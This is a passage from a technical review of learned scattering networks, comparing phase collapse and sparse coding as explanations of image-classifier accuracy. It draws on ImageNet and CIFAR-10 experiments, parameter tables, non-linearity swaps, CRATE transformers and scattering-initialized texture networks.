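The network has a top-1 error of 35.9% on ImageNet and 11.7% on CIFAR-10. So a network with learned channel matrices and no thresholds or biases closes most of the gap in error between the fixed transform and ResNet-18. Its error is also lower than the 42.3% of the 2021 network that learned only P, but the two networks differ in depth as well as in their non-linear function.

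The remaining gap seems to come from discarding too much phase information, since phase can hold useful information about position at large scales. In the last layer of the ImageNet network, neighbouring positions are 64 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. If a photograph of bright sky above dark ground is turned upside down, the response of a wavelet centred on the horizon keeps the same modulus, but its phase changes by half a turn. A network that keeps only the modulus cannot use that response to tell which way up the scene is.

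Guth and colleagues therefore added a skip connection, which passes on the coefficients both with and without the modulus:

xⱼ₊₁ = [ |W Pⱼ xⱼ| , W Pⱼ xⱼ ].

The next channel matrix can use either half or combine them, so training determines at which scales the phase disappears. This change lowers the error to 30.1% on ImageNet and 7.7% on CIFAR-10.

Keeping the phase also helps because two successive wavelet filters with no modulus between them act as a single filter that covers a larger area and responds to a narrower range of frequencies. A modulus at a later layer then removes the phase over that larger area. The paper does not measure how much of the 5.8-point improvement on ImageNet comes from this effect and how much from information about position.

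The skip connection also makes the layer more like an ordinary one. For a real number u, the rectifier equals (u + |u|)/2, so a channel matrix that receives both u and |u| can build a rectifier without a bias. The 30.1% result is therefore for a network that can collapse phases but doesn't have to, while the 35.9% result is for one that must collapse them at every layer.

### What "ResNet accuracy" means here

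The 2021 and 2022 papers both say that their networks reach the accuracy of ResNet-18. This is fair as a statement about errors, since the difference between 30.1% and 30.2% is about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. The networks are also shallower, with about 12 layers against 18 on ImageNet and 8 or 9 against 20 on CIFAR-10, but they are much larger.

| Network | Learned parameters, ImageNet | Learned parameters, CIFAR-10 |
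|---|---|---|
| 2021, with thresholds | 31.2 million | about 11 million |
| 2022, modulus only | 36.0 million | 41.6 million |
| 2022, with skip connection | 62.8 million | 83.1 million |
| ResNet-18 / ResNet-20 | 11.7 million | 0.27 million |

(The CIFAR-10 figure for the 2021 network follows from the layer sizes in the paper.)

According to both papers, the networks are large because the fixed wavelets multiply the number of channels that the next learned matrix has to handle. In the 2021 network, the wavelets turn each channel into 33, with four phases for each of eight directions plus one blurred copy. A layer with 512 channels therefore produces 16,896, and the matrix that reduces these to 512 has 8.65 million weights. The ImageNet network contains two matrices of this size, which together have more weights than all of ResNet-18. In the 2022 network for ImageNet, the wavelets multiply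 the number of channels by nine, and the skip connection doubles that. A network that learns its filters can avoid this expansion by learning only the ones it needs.

This explains only part of the difference on CIFAR-10, where the wavelets and the skip connection multiply the number of channels by ten, but the learned scattering network has about 300 times as many parameters as ResNet-20. Much of the rest is due to width, since the learned scattering network is shallower but has up to 512 channels, while ResNet-20 has at most 64.

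Size alone does not produce the accuracy. On ImageNet, the fixed scattering transform has 25.9 million learned parameters, nearly all in its final layers, but its error is 73.0%. Adding the 2021 network's matrices raises the total to 31.2 million and lowers the error to about 30%. In their conference poster, Guth and colleagues said they were working towards smaller networks by analysing what the channel matrices learn.

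ResNet-18 dates from 2016 and is a modest target today. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured a top-1 error of 9.9% on 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for EVA-02, which they call the best-performing model on ImageNet. Errors that low are hard to interpret because about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong, according to the relabelling by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

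## Tests of which mechanism trained networks use

The learned scattering network can match ResNet-18's accuracy by collapsing phases, but ResNet-18 may work in some other way. To find out, researchers have replaced the non-linear function in a network and measured the loss of accuracy. They have also looked for signs of phase collapse in trained weights.

### Swapping the non-linear function

Guth and colleagues replaced the modulus in the learned scattering network for CIFAR-10 with amplitude reductions, which change the size of each wavelet coefficient but keep its phase. They tried soft-thresholding, with a threshold learned for each channel, and three functions that squash large coefficients: a hyperbolic tangent, a sigmoid and the soft-sign |z|/(1 + |z|).

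| Function | CIFAR-10 error, no skip connections | CIFAR-10 error, skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 40.7% | 19.2% |
| Sigmoid | 38.5% | 17.0% |
| Soft-sign | 39.9% | 19.5% |

Without skip connections, all four amplitude reductions do worse than the fixed scattering transform (27.7%), so on this test the modulus contributes more to performance than the learned channel matrices.

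The paper's second test, on ImageNet, uses an ordinary ResNet-18, which learns its own filters. A network designed around the modulus might be unusually sensitive to losing it, and using a ResNet avoids this problem. Its coefficients are real numbers, so the absolute value takes the place of the modulus.

| ResNet-18 version | ImageNet top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with biases) | 30.2% |
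| No biases, ReLU | 32.6% |
| No biases, absolute value | 35.3% |
| No biases, hyperbolic tangent | 44.6% |
| No biases, soft-sign | 49.3% |
| No biases, soft-thresholding | 50.0% |

The sign-preserving functions again do much worse. Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is "both necessary and sufficient" for separating the classes in complex image collections, but their results don't fully support either part of that claim.

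The absolute value is not sufficient for ResNet-18 to match the standard version's accuracy, and leaves its error 5.1 points higher. Removing the biases accounts for nearly half of that gap, and replacing the rectifier with the absolute value accounts for the rest. The learned scattering network without skip connections has a similar ImageNet error, 35.9%. These two very different designs have errors of 35% to 36% when they must discard sign or phase at every layer, and reach about 30% only when they can keep some of that information.

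The part of the gap due to the biases may depend on how the network is trained. In the swap experiment, the bias-free network had a top-5 error of 12.3%, against 10.9% for the standard one. But in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) trained a slightly modified ResNet-18 without biases to a top-5 error of 11%, which matches the standard network.

An older experiment suggests that it matters where in the network the collapse happens. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, put absolute values into a convolutional network with an ImageNet error of 41.8%. The error fell to 41.1% with absolute values in the first four layers, but rose to 42.4% with seven such layers and 43.3% with nine. They concluded that the modulus alone is not enough for the best accuracy.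 The differences are small, but they fit the idea that phase carries useful information about position at large scales.

The evidence for necessity is stronger, since every sign-preserving function does at least 9 points worse than the absolute value. Some of that gap could arise because these functions make training harder. The hyperbolic tangent and the soft-sign are nearly flat for large inputs, which weakens the error signal that training passes back through the layers. Guth and colleagues left the sigmoid out of the ImageNet test because learning its parameters was unstable. But flatness can't explain the whole gap, because soft-thresholding keeps a slope of 1 for large inputs and still had the highest ImageNet error.

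Sign-preserving functions also have a more basic limitation. In a chain of such functions and linear maps with no added constants, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so the chain can't give the same non-zero response to a pattern and its photographic negative. The absolute value removes this restriction, but so does a rectifier, which keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The swaps are good evidence that a classifier needs something other than amplitude reduction, but weaker evidence that it has to discard phases altogether.

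### The case for sparse coding

The main rival explanation is sparse coding, and there are good arguments for it. The sparse-coding algorithm in Mallat's 2020 network starts from a code of zero, so its first step is ReLU(Dᵀβ − λ), an ordinary network layer with Dᵀ as the filters and λ as the bias. Vardan Papyan, Jeremias Sulam, Michael Elad and others used this likeness to interpret whole convolutional networks as sparse-coding algorithms. On this view, the purpose of the biases is to remove coefficients too small to matter.

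Some networks that derive partly from sparse coding are also far more accurate than any of Mallat's. Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced one called CRATE in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). It is a transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and combines information from different tokens in a step called attention. The group derives each layer from the goal of making

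R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

as large as possible. Z holds the tokens. R measures how widely they spread overall, Rᶜ measures how widely they spread within a set of low-dimensional subspaces U, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero coefficients. In the design, an attention step reduces Rᶜ and so compresses the tokens. A sparse-coding step then takes its output Y and computes

Z = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ),

where η is a step size. This has the same form as a layer of Mallat's 2020 network.

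*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet accuracies of 83.2% and 85.1% for two sizes of an improved CRATE. These error rates are about half of ResNet-18's, but a transformer differs from ResNet-18 in much more than sparse coding.

It is less clear that trained CRATE networks carry out the steps in their design. According to the book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), each layer lowers the measures of compression and sparsity as an image passes through. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found more mixed results in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. In a simplified network with only attention steps, those steps raised Rᶜ instead of lowering it, because the derivation drops a term from an approximation.

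In full networks with random weights, the combined measure fell over the first nine layers, as it should, and then rose. Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 raised it at almost every layer, so training did not make the networks better at the task built into their design. Even so, the measure was better than several standard measures at predicting how well different versions handled new images. Adding it to the training objective also improved accuracy.

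The learned dictionary in CRATE seems to contribute little. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes a version without it that has about 32% fewer parameters. Accuracy fell only from 96.01% to 95.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.04% to 80.26% on CIFAR-100.

Guth and colleagues had already given a more general reply to the sparse-coding account in 2022. They pointed out that the accurate sparse-coding networks either use codes with no negative coefficients or contain extra rectifier or modulus layers. All of these act on sign or phase, and they suggested that this, not sparsity, makes the networks accurate. Their examples include the 2020 and 2021 networks from Mallat's own group. They were therefore revising the group's earlier explanations, which credited sparse codes (2020) and then, in part, concentration by soft-thresholding (2021).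 CRATE came later, but its sparse-coding step also ends in a rectifier, so the same reply applies to it.

The reply shows that these networks are not clean evidence for sparsity, but it does not show that they work by removing signs. If a dictionary contains both a vector d and its opposite −d, non-negative codes can keep the sign, because a change of sign moves the coefficient from one vector to the other. A direct test would train the same sparse-coding network with and without negative coefficients. The swaps in ResNet-18 come closest to this test, but ResNet-18 was not designed as a sparse-coding network.

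### Traces of phase collapse in trained filters

If ordinary networks build a modulus out of rectifiers, their filters should come in groups that share a pattern and differ only in phase. Guth and colleagues point to the first layer of AlexNet, where Shang and colleagues had found pairs of this kind. For each filter, Shang and colleagues found the most nearly opposite filter and measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer, the cosines were clearly more negative than for random filters. The difference shrank gradually over the next four layers, so the pairs suggest this mechanism mainly at the start of the network.

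Even there, the pairs are ambiguous, because the next layer can add their rectified outputs, which removes the sign, or subtract them, which restores it. Shang and colleagues thought that AlexNet learns the pairs to preserve the sign, the opposite of a collapse. Approximating the complex modulus well would also require filters a quarter-cycle apart, but they tested only for opposite filters.

The weights of the following layer give better evidence of how a network uses such pairs. Shang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet in which each of the first seven layers automatically passes on both ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) for each filter response u. If the next layer used only |u|, it would give both outputs the same weights, and the two sets of weights would have a correlation of 1. The average correlation was between 0.13 and 0.46, depending on the layer, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for unrelated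 outputs. The network therefore did not simply discard the sign, although it could easily have done so. Its error was 40.0%, compared with 42.4% for the version with absolute values in the same seven layers.

### What the channel matrices learn

Guth, Ménard and colleagues propose that the individual weights in the channel matrices of a learned scattering network are largely random. In their rainbow model, each row of a matrix, which holds the weights of one output channel, is an independent draw from a probability distribution, and training shapes only the distribution. The simplest version uses Gaussian distributions with average zero. A layer's matrix is then

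W = G C^{1/2},

where the entries of G are independent standard Gaussian numbers and C is a covariance matrix. All that the layer has learned is in C.

In trained networks C has approximately low rank, so only a few directions matter. In a small 128-channel network for CIFAR-10, about 30 directions were enough to preserve the accuracy. On ImageNet, the effective number of directions grew with depth from about 10 to 60 in both a learned scattering network and a ResNet-18.

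To test whether the covariance C is enough, the researchers trained a learned scattering network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, estimated C for each layer, and used the estimates to draw entirely new weights. New weights in one layer rotate its output, so the researchers rotated the next layer's covariance to match before drawing from it. At the largest width, the trained network was 92% accurate. The resampled network reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier.

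The network therefore keeps most of its accuracy when every individual channel weight is replaced. The 89% is less striking beside another group's 90% on CIFAR-10, which the paper also mentions. That group's method corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network and learns no features. The way the weights changed during training supports the model better. Training mostly stretched the initial random weights along a few directions and left their relative positions nearly unchanged.

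The Gaussian version fits less well as networks become narrower, and on ImageNet it was inadequate at the widths people use in practice. It also relies on the fixed wavelets, because a single Gaussian distribution cannot produce the selective spatial filters that ordinary networks learn.

All the resampled networks use a modulus with skip connections, so the experiment does not compare phase collapse with thresholding. It is relevant to the 2022 explanation of why depth helps, which is that training finds channel combinations that are sparse for some classes and not for others. If random combinations from the right subspace do nearly as well as trained ones, then on CIFAR-10 the choice of subspace matters more than the exact tuning of each channel.

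Individual channels may matter more on ImageNet, where other researchers have found some that respond to particular kinds of object. Mallat also said in a CNRS News interview, *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025), that networks begin by computing a wavelet transform, but that some neurons in deeper layers respond to something as specific as a face. He compared these layers to rich, specialised dictionaries "whose properties remain poorly understood by scientists". His group's 2020 paper used similar language, which he applied here to the layers that wavelets explain least.

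### Explaining a design and explaining its weights

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that explaining a network's design does not explain its trained weights. A sparse-coding network computes sparse codes whatever its dictionary contains, so calling it that does not explain what it has learned. They call such explanations generic, whereas a specific explanation would link the trained values themselves to a known algorithm. By this standard, phase collapse explains what the wavelets and the modulus do, but not what a given set of channel matrices computes.

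Their remedy is to start from a known algorithm and limit how far training moves away from it. They tried this on textures, with the scattering transform as the algorithm. They treat a texture as a sample from a random process whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image, so averages over one image estimate those statistics. Scattering coefficients are such averages.

They built a network whose initial weights Θ₀ compute the scattering transform exactly, then trained it with a penalty λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖² on how far the weights Θ moved from Θ₀. They also proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. For M training images and weights within a distance R of Θ₀, the bound scales roughly as R/√M, provided that small changes to the weights have little effect on the output.

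The test collections were DTD (textures photographed in everyday settings), EuroSAT (satellite images), MinC-2500 (materials in ordinary photographs) and SuroTex (a large set of textures). The table gives test accuracy when all the training data is used. The last column gives results for a network built from the blocks of Mallat's 2021 design.

| Collection | Fixed scattering | Random start | Scattering start, no penalty | Scattering start, λ = 1 | 2021 design |
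|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4% | 34.1% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MinC-2500 | 40.6% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 69.6% |
| SuroTex | 94.6% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

Without the penalty, scattering initialization gives clearly higher accuracy than random initialization on DTD, but the advantage is much smaller on the other datasets. It is larger when training data are scarce. With 0.5% of the EuroSAT training images, accuracy is 64.8% with scattering initialization and 45.4% with random initialization.

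The case for limiting how far the filters move is weaker. With all the training data, the network with no penalty is more accurate than the one with λ = 1 on every dataset, by 7 points on MinC-2500. However, the penalty keeps the filters closer to wavelets, which makes the network easier to interpret.

The 2021 design does badly on DTD, where it fits nearly all the training images but classifies few of the test images correctly. On MinC-2500, the collection least like pure textures, it scores 12 points higher, although its training does not tie its channel matrices to a known algorithm.
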